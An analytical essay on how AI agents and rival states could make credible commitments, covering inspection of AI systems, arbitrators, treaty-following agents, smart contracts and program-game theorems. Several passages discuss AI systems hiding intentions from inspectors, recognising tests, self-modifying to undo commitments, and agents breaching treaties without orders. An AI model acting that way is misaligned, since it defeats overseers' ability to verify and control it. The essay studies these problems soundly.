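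Leskelä considers several ways AI systems could become easier to inspect. Advanced systems might discover simpler foundations for intelligence than human researchers have found and rebuild themselves on these, especially if being readable wins them better deals. In that case, the first powerful AI systems would be poor at making commitments, but their successors would be much better. Designers could also choose readable models from the start. Some researchers argue that many different models can perform the same prediction task, so a few of them are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence, where competition also rewards efficiency. Designers could instead build an agent from modules small enough to examine one at a time. But she thinks a capable agent could probably still use an honest-looking module for a dishonest purpose, because its parts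 are unlikely to be separate enough to prevent this.

Even a perfectly readable system could cheat by acting before the inspection. Suppose B locks the storehouse that will hold next year's pie, gives the only key to a friend, and then rebuilds itself into a readable form with no memory of the lock. A can read every line of B and find only a sincere intention to share. Leskelä argues more generally that it would take a lot of resources to make sure an agent hasn't secretly changed something relevant in its environment beforehand. A could demand that B disclose everything relevant, but she considers this impossibly strict, since tiny differences between what two agents believe can matter. So A would have to investigate B's surroundings and history as well as B itself, which is much more work than reading a program.

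Leskelä also published her analysis on a web forum, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, and some commenters there were more hopeful. One thought it at least somewhat likely that scrutinising an advanced neural network will be easier than hiding intentions in it, perhaps even without much information about how its developers trained it. Both this and the opposite view are guesses, and Leskelä agrees that whether hiding or finding is easier is a fundamental question. She adds that the answer may differ between pairs of agents, because a more capable agent can exploit the blind spots of a less capable one. If B's growing strength comes from better AI, A should inspect B this year, because by next year B may be able to hide things that A can't find.

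### An arbitrator and a network of partial trust

If the parties can't inspect each other, they could build an arbitrator that can. Leskelä imagines a system with far more computing power than any of the agents it examines and probably no goals of its own. It would tell each party whether the other's commitment was genuine but wouldn't punish anybody, which might make it acceptable to agents who disagree about what the laws should be. If several agents built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. AI companies, safety organisations, or a single agent that others already found unusually credible could also start the project.

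It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be than its clients. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists mapped their connections years ago, yet Leskelä notes that humans, with billions of neurons each, still mostly fail to understand it. She therefore expects an arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behavior, as a detective would. A commenter questioned the comparison because researchers seem to know the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, so they can't simulate it. Someone inspecting a neural network would have the weights and could run it as often as they liked.

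Cost is the arbitrator's main weakness. It would have to grow as its clients grew, and they would pay for it out of what their deals earned. Leskelä suggests that the expense might be temporary, since the parties may need an arbitrator only during an unstable early period, until they have made most of the valuable commitments. Another commenter asked whether she was really describing a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. An arbitrator that only announces its findings isn't a singleton, but a system that is more capable than all the others and depends on their contributions would be close to becoming one. The parties would therefore need some assurance about the arbitrator too.

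The less demanding alternative is a network of partial trust. Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C, who are strangers, can then verify their agreements through B. Leskelä points to work in game theory on how to divide the gains from such arrangements, including the Myerson value, a formula that gives a larger share to players who connect others. This would give B a reason to offer the service. The scheme assumes that trust weakens little as it passes along the chain. If each link is independently right 90 percent of the time, all the links are right 81 percent of the time in a chain of two, but only 59 percent in a chain of five. Parties also can't easily create links where none exist, although human developers might do so while building the systems.

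Leskelä also discusses simple automatic devices, which outsiders can easily understand because they involve almost no intelligence. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear controls that sensor readings alone could trigger. Such devices suit threats better than trade, since "destroy the city if attacked" is easier to mechanise than a contract with a hundred clauses. But they are dangerous when their designers fail to foresee something, and she mentions that unusual weather has nearly caused accidental nuclear launches.

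### Knowing is not enforcing

Even if all these doubts were wrong and A could read B perfectly, that ability would help far more with some of a guarantor's four jobs than with others.

Detecting a breach becomes much easier, because A can see it coming. Judging a breach becomes easier too, since an inspector might be able to tell whether an AI system in command ordered an attack or its troops acted on their own. The parties could still argue over whether the treaty forbade the attack, but they would at least agree on what happened.

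Knowing B's plans does not give A the power to punish B by making it worse off. B gains 0.5 by keeping the half pie it promised A, whether or not A knows a year in advance that it will. A could use its knowledge to attack today, but that would start the war both sides wanted to avoid. Protection also takes strength. A disarmed guerrilla who could read the opposing general's mind would know when the attack was coming but would have no weapons to resist it.

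Supporters of inspection reply that a conditional program prevents the breach, so nobody has to punish it. This is logically right for quick exchanges. In an agreement that runs for years, however, the program that A read must still control the other party's actions when the time comes to share.

### What A needs to know about next year

B will give A all of this year's pie whatever B's intentions are, because A could win a war now. A therefore learns almost nothing about those intentions from B's good behavior this year. A needs to know whether B's system will hand over half of the next pie once B is strong enough to keep all of it.

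AI systems might behave well as long as humans are in control, and humans can't cleanly test what the systems would do if they had control. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicated.

A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposed a partial solution for two neural networks that can't interpret each other. They could exchange copies, and each could run the other's copy in made-up situations where it has a chance to betray its partner. A could put a copy of B into an imagined next year and watch whether it shares, without giving up any real power. But the copy must not realise it is in a test, and a system that takes in a constant stream of information about the world is much harder to fool than a player in a program game.

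Even if the copy shares, A has learned only about the system it copied, and B has a year to change that system. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this difficulty for states. They ask whether the United States, if it had far more powerful AI than its rivals, could credibly promise not to "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival. One of their proposals, which resembles a conditional program, is for the United States to build AI systems that refuse to help with trampling even when their operators ask. They describe several ways this could fail over time.

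The simplest way to change a model after an inspection is to retrain it. Anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so a rival would need evidence that nobody has altered the model since the inspection. B's system might also modify itself. The sharing rule will lower B's payoff by 0.5 next year, so the system has a reason to edit the rule if it can do so and aims to increase B's payoff.

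One commenter on Leskelä's analysis used to think that inspecting networks was pointless in practice because agents could modify themselves or create successors. The commenter later came to believe that inspection could be enough in some situations if an agent commits in advance to using a particular network, for example through a blockchain (a shared digital record that no single party can alter). This could work well when the network controls only assets on the blockchain, such as digital money, but it wouldn't stop B from putting a different network in charge of its army.

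Successor systems are a further problem, because AI systems already help to develop them. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same guarantee. They consider this extremely hard to achieve, and risky even if it works. Developers want to be able to correct mistaken goals in an AI system, and a method that locks in respect for other states could also lock in something malicious. Owners could also get around the guarantee, because a system that refuses to attack anyone might still make scientific discoveries that they later turn into weapons and use without its help.

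### Promises from a party that nobody can punish

If B can replace its program, A has to consider what B will want to do next year. Political scientists have studied how states make sacrifices so that others will believe their promises, and Patell and Guest apply this work to a state that expects to have overwhelming power.

Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 by trampling its rivals once it is strong enough, and 0 by leaving them alone. The table shows how different losses would affect its choice.

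| What the state does now | Payoff if it later tramples | Payoff if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Makes a public promise that would cost it 3 in reputation to break | 7 | 0 |
| Spends 3 that it never gets back | 7 | −3 |
| Deposits 3, which it loses if it tramples | 7 | 0 |
| Deposits 12, which it loses if it tramples | −2 | 0 |

Only the deposit of 12 changes what the state will do. The unrecoverable payment doesn't reveal which states are aggressive either, because an aggressive state would gain more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is strong, and so would be willing to pay. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains the aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by trampling.

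The reputational penalty for breaking an agreement is unlikely to be that large. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefit, and other states can punish only a country that still needs them. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and people who gain great power may start to want different things. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. It would remain even if an inspector could prove that today's leaders were sincere.

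A large deposit, which Patell and Guest call an escrow, looks more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a fortune by today's standards may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich, and such a country might be able to take its chips back by force. Their partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once. The host would be a guarantor, since it would have to notice the breach, judge it and punish it. But it would need only the means to destroy some chips, much less than Walter's guarantors needed.

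Patell and Guest also discuss machines that could do the punishing or protecting. A state could install a mechanism that cuts the power to its own military data centers if it attacks first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar structure, in that a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Or a state could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Both ideas require a machine to determine who attacked whom, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon designed only to stay out of certain territory has the easier task of determining its own location. Rivals would still need inspections to check that the state had installed these devices, hadn't tampered with them and wasn't building other weapons without them, but the devices would do the enforcing. Patell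 and Guest regard all of this as speculative and far from anything governments would accept today.

### When a second inspection helps

Since one inspection can't rule out later changes, A could inspect B regularly. This works well if cheating is slow and A can still respond when it finds out. Suppose A and B both scrap their weapons, and rebuilding them takes twelve months. With monthly inspections, a cheater could rebuild for at most about a month before the other side started rebuilding too. With yearly inspections, it could finish rebuilding before anyone noticed.

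Regular inspections don't solve the problem of the two pies. If B changed its system while A's chance of winning was still 0.7, A could get as much by fighting as B had promised. So B has no reason to change it early and can wait until fighting is worth nothing to A, then change the system and keep the whole pie. A's monthly inspections would find nothing wrong until then.

Leskelä sees the same weakness in relying on a good reputation. If the stakes keep rising, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. An agent that might wipe out its competitors also needn't worry about future dealings with them. A commenter replied that the parties could use their early dealings to steer towards a future in which many small interactions, rather than a few large ones, decide the important matters. That would give agents a reason to stay honest for longer.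 But, as in Walter's cases of gradual disarmament, small steps stop protecting a party once it can no longer respond to a breach.

Much therefore depends on whether AI will shift power gradually or all at once. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps that come sooner in some fields than in others and take years to produce real advantages, with no single moment that would let one country dominate the rest. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but thinks they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy relies mainly on resilience, including the ability to retaliate after any attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop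 ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Both proposals have a state protect itself, so that it depends less on a rival's promises or on an outside guarantor.

Fearon gives a reason to think weaker states could keep this ability. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even a state with vastly superior AI could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation. A first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If missile defenses became very good, a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities instead. This is a serious objection to the idea that one decisive move will be possible, at least between nuclear powers. The objection is weaker for parties without such weapons, and Fearon says he has no considered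 view on AI systems that act as agents in their own right. A threat of nuclear retaliation is also more believable when a state's survival is at stake than when its rival has only kept half a pie.

Mueller warns in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that fear of a decisive move could cause a war even if the move is impossible. But Patell and Guest think uncertainty can make restraint easier to demonstrate. A rival may doubt that overwhelming power is achievable, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If the rival gave each of these claims an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the risk of trampling at one in eight. The United States would then only need to keep that risk below the level at which a preventive war seemed worthwhile. Inspection could help by giving the rival better evidence about American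 AI systems, but that evidence might also convince it that the danger was greater than it had thought.

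## The middle position: building systems made to be inspected

A and B may never learn to inspect each other's internals, but they could watch each other build a new system and check it from the first line of its code. That system can be simpler than either of them. If they then give it control of whatever the deal concerns, their private intentions matter much less.

### Building a successor together

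An early version of this idea, called secure joint construction, comes from online discussions about advanced AI. Two AI systems bargain until they agree on a program. They then build a machine to run it, and each monitors the construction to make sure the machine runs the program they agreed on. Finally, both transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down. Two people could do much the same by programming a robot together and handing it everything they own before they die.

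Merging needs the same technology as exchanging source code, though it sounds far more drastic. When B meets A for the first time, B must prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. One way is for B to build a replacement for itself while A watches. A sees that the replacement runs the promised code, and B then hands it all its resources and shuts down. To merge, A only has to do the same. So anyone who thinks AI systems could prove their code to strangers has little reason to dismiss merging as far-fetched. Supporters of both ideas simply assume that the technology will exist.

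Supporters also conjectured that the two methods make the same deals possible, and participants in the discussion proved this for two players. In their model of merging, each player names a complete plan for both players, plus a fallback move. If the plans match, the machine carries them out; otherwise, each player's fallback applies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B can both name "we both cooperate", with defection as the fallback, and get 2 each. If one player names a different plan, the other defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. In general, the players can reach any outcome that gives each at least its threat point, as they can with Tennenholtz's programs.

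Some deals require a coin toss, and the discussion produced a way to do this without a trusted coin. Each player submits the agreed program together with a randomly chosen 0 or 1. The programs add the two numbers and pick one outcome if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. Neither player can bias the result alone, provided they submit at the same moment. A player who saw the other's number first could choose the outcome.

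### Cheating at the handover

The transfer of resources creates its own commitment problem, since whoever transfers first seems to depend on the other to follow. Supporters of merging reply that the machine's program can remove this risk. If only one party transfers, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted. It carries out the deal only if both transfer, so whoever goes first loses nothing by doing so.

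This works in theory, but a machine that can act exactly as A would must contain something like A's mind, which may be exactly what B can't read. A simpler option is for the machine to return A's resources if B fails to deliver, as long as A hasn't shut down yet. The parties could also transfer their resources in small steps, though some resources can't be divided, such as a privilege an outsider has granted to one of them.

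Resources that B secretly holds back are harder to deal with. The machine can count what it has received but not what B has kept. B might hand over its visible army, keep a hidden arsenal and secretly build a second successor to command it. A could not detect this by watching the construction of the joint machine. As one critic of the proposal pointed out, A would also have to trust everyone who owes B allegiance.

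The best reply is that a second successor would be fairly harmless without resources, and large resources are hard to hide. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents and international agreements, considers how a state might conceal a data center, for example by repurposing a Bitcoin mine or building underground. It says many states would probably struggle, because rivals can look for telltale loads on the power grid and use ordinary espionage. But a copy of a system's weights fits on a few hard drives, so B could keep one and find the hardware to run it later.

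Other critics asked how A and B could merge if they disagreed about what the machine should do. The answer was that joint construction deals only with enforcement, so the parties must first agree on a design.

### Delegates with one task

Few parties would shut themselves down to get half of what they are bargaining over. They could instead build a delegate, a separate system that carries out one agreement and controls only what that agreement concerns. If the delegate's instructions are short, an auditor can read all of them.

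*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a delegate of this kind for AI agents that companies hire out. In its example, a family engages a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favor hotels that pay the agency a commission, so a program called the Airlock holds the family's passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The contract forbids the agent to commit more than 2,000 euros, to disclose the passport to anyone but the consulate, or to book a hotel rated below 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose in advance.

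The agent can act only through the Airlock's tools and must attach to every request a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and then performs the action or refuses. In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later a fraudulent email asks for the passport, and that request fails too. Once the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back.

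The Airlock needs a proof only about a single action, whereas FairBot needs one about a program. The agent has to supply the proof, so the agent itself can be as opaque as a brain. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, and they wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of what each tool does. These are much easier to examine than an agent's mind, but they can be wrong. Somebody recently used an AI model to search for bugs in Rocq, a tool similar to Lean, and found seven ways to make it accept a proof of a false theorem. The developers have since fixed them. And if the description of the booking tool left out a cancellation fee, the agent could prove that it was within budget and still overspend.

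The Airlock works mostly through custody. The agent can't misuse the passport because it never receives the contents. But the Airlock has no control over the agency's human staff, who could call the hotel the next day and cancel the room.

### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. The proposal responds to a worry that ordinary AI agents will make treaties harder to keep. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse, tell the press or fear prosecution. A loyal AI agent might do none of these things, and might even breach the treaty without an order if that would benefit its government. Other states couldn't easily tell whether the government had intended the breach, so even a government that meant to keep its word would find it hard to convince them.

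The developers would build the treaty's text and a procedure for applying it into the agent. Before acting, the agent looks for provisions that the action might breach and considers how to interpret them. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or a tribunal's rulings. It then estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses to act if the risk is above a limit the parties have set. The agent has to base its decision on whether the action is lawful, not on the consequences of a breach for its government. An agent that considered only those consequences would break the treaty whenever its government would benefit, which is what A fears B will do next year.

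If agents like this ran B's storehouse, they would send A half the pie even if B ordered them to stop. The article addresses a similar case, in which countries that lead in AI promise to share the benefits with countries that lag behind.

#### What the other side must check

A would no longer have to monitor every order that B's officials give, but it would have to verify that B's agents are the ones B promised to use, with the same weights. It would also have to check that the next model, which may replace them within months, will follow the treaty, and that B is not running other agents in a hidden data center or through a private company whose actions it can disown. The article suggests comparing the weights in B's data centers with those of an approved model, or having the agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits a random sample of their legal judgments. It also considers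 making the agents responsible for their successors' compliance but, like Patell and Guest, warns that this could be dangerous.

Verifying that B runs the approved model would not show that the model follows the treaty when it matters. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and believe to be binding. The models correctly described how a lawyer should establish such a rule, but when Deeks and Hollis pressed them on how they had reached their own answers, they turned out to have used a different and less reliable method. Deeks and Hollis suggest that governments might not care, as long as they can test the agents until everyone accepts the answers. The agents would then be in much the same position as human judges, whose minds nobody can read either. But those tests would take place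 before B is strong enough to ignore A, so they run into the King Lear problem.

B could also try to change what the agents do without changing their weights. Under international law, the meaning of a treaty depends partly on how the parties have applied it since they signed. If the agents look online for evidence of how the parties have applied it, B can plant some. A pro-Russian network of websites has already published as many as 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In one set of tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The obvious defense is to let the agents use only authenticated records.

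#### What stays with states and courts

Negotiators would still have to agree on the treaty, and no text covers every case. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore suggests a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could settle disputes as they arise and rule on hypothetical cases in advance to give the agents more precedents. Many clauses have several defensible readings, and each government will want agents that choose the one it prefers. Without a common judge, A's agents and B's could sincerely apply the same sentence differently.

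States would also remain answerable for breaches. The article argues that existing law can be read to treat an AI agent's conduct as that of the state that deploys it, and recommends writing this into the treaty. Otherwise a sophisticated agent, being neither a state nor a state's representative, might reason that the treaty binds only states and not itself. But if the agents fail once B is powerful, A will have a strong legal claim that it cannot enforce.

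The article describes today's agents as too unreliable for any of this and discusses more capable ones. Even those would bind a government only in the conduct it leaves to them.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain. Many computers run it and compare results, so its owner can't quietly edit it or switch it off. Suppose B's pie is digital money. B could lock half of it in a smart contract that pays A next year, and A wouldn't need to know B's intentions or even who B is. Smart contracts are closer to the program game than any other existing technology, because the code that A reads is the code that runs, and it controls the asset directly.

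Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, recommend these systems as a testing ground for cooperation between AI agents, because they already face determined cheats with millions or even billions of dollars at stake. The record so far shows that a contract can execute perfectly and still fail to protect the people who rely on it. For example, an operator has to decide which transactions enter the ledger first. If the operator sees A's large order for an asset, it can buy first, let A's order push up the price, and sell at a profit. A then pays more than it otherwise would have, even though every program ran as written.

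A contract also depends on reports from outside the ledger. If B's payment is conditional on A not having attacked, something has to report whether A attacked, and either party might corrupt that report. Sun and colleagues add that most working systems look for false claims afterwards and penalize whoever made them, rather than preventing them. This fails when a single deception can earn far more than the penalty, and they mention incidents in which such an imbalance cost 20 million dollars. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct would be safer. In 2023, these could handle neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them run 10 to 20 times more slowly.

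People can also change the ledger itself. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. The Ethereum community then adopted a changed version of the ledger that restored the investors' money. A smart contract therefore binds its parties only as long as the people who maintain the ledger accept its results.

If the pie is grain in a storehouse, a smart contract can hold a token that entitles A to half of it, but whoever guards the door decides whether to honor the token. B could still deposit money in a smart contract as security, but this has the same limits as the escrow that Patell and Guest describe.

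### A proof about a wrapper

In *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), Ondras used Lean to check a commitment device for AI agents that can't read each other. Each agent makes a binding declaration to a piece of software, the wrapper, about whether it will cooperate or defect, instead of playing the game directly.

The proof covers games with the structure of a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, while each can catch a hare alone. With typical payoffs, the game looks like this:

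| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players would like to hunt the stag, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing. Cooperating is better for A only if A is more than two-thirds sure that B will cooperate too, so two cautious players may both hunt hares instead.

A wrapper could make both agents cooperate if both have declared that they will, and otherwise make both defect. A then earns 3 if both declare cooperation and 2 otherwise, so A can't lose by declaring cooperation and may gain. Ondras proves that this holds for his wrapper in every two-player game of the Stag Hunt type and in a class of similar games with more players. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by switching alone, but it is worse for every agent than mutual cooperation.

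The result assumes that every agent has to go through the wrapper and that the wrapper's source of information, which Ondras calls an oracle, is truthful. He states the second assumption explicitly in Lean and shows that it isn't trivially true by giving an example of an oracle that violates it. He only sketches how hardware attestation or digital identities might satisfy it in practice. Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't check whether a real agent can act without going through the wrapper.

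How much this matters depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to bypass the wrapper, because doing so would get it 2 instead of 3. The gunslingers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The wrapper would make cooperation safe for them too, but an agent that bypassed it while its partner was bound to cooperate would get 3 instead of 2. B will be similarly tempted next year. So the assumption that nobody can bypass the wrapper is fairly mild in the games that Ondras studies and very demanding in the ones that lead to war.

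### An enforcer that rivals build together

A speculative proposal from 2026 applies joint construction to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war between a rising power and the power it is overtaking. Rival states would let their AI systems negotiate a settlement, then hand their weapons to an AI that enforces the terms. States have created an enforcer over themselves before, as when the American states gave a federal government control of their military power, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution that much. They might trust an AI if it came with strong guarantees that it would follow the agreed rules indefinitely.

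The proposal keeps the guarantor and uses inspection to decide whether it deserves trust. It concedes that a model's weights don't by themselves reveal how it will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and that any method of verification needs verifying in turn. But advanced AI systems could train the guarantor together, inspect each other's weights, and keep the guarantor's weights in joint custody. Leaders wouldn't have to follow the details if they trusted their own AI systems, which by then might already be running their armies. The checks wouldn't need to be perfect, because the parties only have to prefer the deal to the risk of war or of falling hopelessly behind.

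That last point seems right to me, but timing is a serious difficulty. One reader objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become unbearable and lead to war before anyone completes a deal. The settlement would also favor whoever held power when the parties signed it, perhaps permanently. If the AI systems were personally loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could use the settlement to dispossess everyone else.

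*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) gives a reason to start early. While the United States and China don't know which of them will win, both should prefer a guaranteed share of future power to a gamble for all of it. As the likely winner becomes clearer, they have less to gain from such a deal. A commenter on the essay suggested that the two countries build a single "consensus" superintelligence that each could influence to some degree, and thought this would also solve enforcement. Another replied that countries that can cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. That may well be wiser, but a promise not to build something has no obvious delegate to carry it out, so the two countries would again have to watch each other.

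### What the principal keeps

To judge any of these designs, A should ask whether the delegate controls everything with which B, its principal, could break the deal.

Suppose B places next year's pie in a jointly built machine that will give each side half, but keeps its army. Even if the machine works perfectly and A has watched every step of its construction, B will attack next year, because fighting is worth 0.6 to B and the machine would give it only 0.5. Now suppose B also gives the machine enough soldiers to lower B's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, with instructions to defend the agreed split. Attacking is then worth only 0.4 to B, less than its share from the machine, so B doesn't attack.

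The delegate therefore doesn't need to hold everything, but whatever B keeps must be too little to make a breach worthwhile. For the travel agent, a passport and 300 euros may be enough. A state would have to hand over its weapons, the factories that could replace them, and any AI system that could invent new ones. A can verify what the delegate controls by reading its code, but has to search B's territory to find out what B has kept.

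## How accurate must inspection be?

A will sometimes miss something, whether it reads B's code, tests B's system or searches B's territory for a hidden arsenal. The theorems about programs that read each other do not allow for such mistakes. An actual agreement has to survive some errors, and how many it can survive depends mainly on how much one side would gain from a betrayal and how much the other would lose.

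### The arithmetic of errors

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Suppose A inspects B before the game and makes a deal only if B passes. An honest B always passes and earns 2. A dishonest B disguises its plan to defect, and the disguise works with probability m. It earns 3 if it passes and 0 if A detects the plan, for an average of 3m. B therefore does better by being honest as long as m is below 2/3, so even an inspector who missed six cheats in ten would deter cheating.

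The required accuracy is this low because a successful betrayal earns B only 1 more than honesty. If it were worth 200 instead of 3, B's average payoff from cheating would be 200m, and m would have to be below 1 percent.

A also has to decide whether to trust a party that has passed. Let p be the probability that such a party is a defector. If A cooperates, it gains 2 with probability 1 − p and loses 1 with probability p, for an average of 2 − 3p. This is better than no deal if p is below 2/3. If A lost 198 instead of 1 when cheated, the average would be 2 − 200p, and p would have to be below 1 percent. Higher stakes therefore require more accurate inspection for both sides.

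The two probabilities differ because p also depends on how common defectors are. Suppose an inspection misses one disguised defector in ten, and 200 parties take it. If half of them are defectors, 100 honest parties and 10 defectors pass, so p is about 9 percent. If only one in ten is a defector, 180 honest parties and 2 defectors pass, so p is about 1 percent. An inspection that is good enough when most parties are honest can therefore be useless when most are defectors. If m is high enough to make cheating profitable, more parties will cheat, which raises p.

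In the example of the two pies, A can fight a war worth 1.4 instead of making a deal, so it has less to gain by trusting B. The agreed division gives A 1.5 if B keeps to it and 1 if B keeps all of next year's pie, so A should accept only if it puts the chance of betrayal below 20 percent. B gets 0.5 by being honest, 1 by cheating successfully, and 0.2 if A detects the cheating and attacks. Honesty is therefore better for B if m, the chance that inspection misses a cheat, is below 37.5 percent. A could demand better terms to make up for the risk, but that would make cheating more tempting. If B had to hand over 0.7 of next year's pie instead of half, A could tolerate a 43 percent chance of betrayal, but inspection could miss only 12.5 percent of cheats.

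Real inspections also fail some honest parties. If half of all honest parties fail, honesty earns only 1 on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and m has to be below 1/3 instead of 2/3. An inspector can always reduce m to zero by failing everybody, and high stakes push inspectors in that direction, but then nobody gets a deal.

A second inspection helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two such inspections that each miss 10 percent of cheats would together miss only 1 percent. But two inspectors who use the same method would probably miss the same cheats, so the second would add little. A penalty can also make up for weak detection, as a guarantor's fine does. If B forfeited a deposit of 200 when caught, cheating for a gain of 200 would pay only if the inspection missed more than half of all cheats.

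### Changes that leave no trace

This arithmetic assumes that every kind of cheating has some chance of being discovered. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when cheating has no chance of being discovered.

In this model, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program its opponent submitted, rather than the opponent's code. The list depends on what the opponent actually submitted. At one extreme, the list gives the right program a probability of 1, which produces Tennenholtz's program game. At the other, the list is the same whatever the opponent submits, which produces the ordinary game, where the players see nothing of each other.

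A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any list that program might receive, and any action the player might prefer, there must be another program that takes that action on receiving that list and produces the same list for the opponent as the original program.

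If both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game (leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random). Suppose A's program cooperates, although A would earn more by defecting. A could then submit a program that defects but looks the same to B. B's program would receive the same list and act as before, so A would earn more, which means the original programs were not in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each side's action must therefore be its best reply to the other's, as in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, every equilibrium of the ordinary game is also an equilibrium outcome of the program game, because the players can submit programs that ignore the lists and always take those actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

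The first part of the proof applies to each player separately, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma a single opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation. If only B has undetectable deviations, B will defect in every such equilibrium, and A can do no better than to defect too, even if A is perfectly transparent.

What B discloses must also let A tell a system that shares the pie from one that keeps it. B might truthfully reveal who built its system, how large it is and what data its developers used. If both kinds of system could fit that description, A has learned nothing that would support a deal.

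Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to black-box testing, where an inspector can run a system but can't look inside it. If A sees only how B's system behaves on a set of test inputs, B can choose a system that behaves perfectly on those inputs and arbitrarily on all others. Testing can deter this only if the system can't tell a real situation from a test, so AI models that recognise tests are a serious worry. A's idea of running a copy of B in an imagined next year is a black-box test.

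The theorem applies only if B can hide every possible change. Most actual inspections would catch some changes and miss others, so the outcome would depend on how much each side can see.

### How much the programs must see

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above. One program always cooperates and one always defects. Two are FairBot and its mirror image CUPOD, which defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. The other four run their opponent against simple test programs and respond to what the opponent does. For example, one cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

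Searching through all proofs of a realistic length would take far too long, so the researchers proved what the programs would do instead of running them, and checked the proofs in Lean. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean. One result confirms, for the proof system the researchers chose, a conjecture by Critch and colleagues that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, and swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot must be the one that defects.

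With full transparency, the game has three groups of equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random. In the first group both players always cooperate, and in the second both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use FairBot at least one time in nine, and FairBot is the only program that all of these equilibria require.

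The researchers also simulated replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. In most, FairBot survived alongside the constant cooperator and the program that tests its opponent against a constant cooperator.

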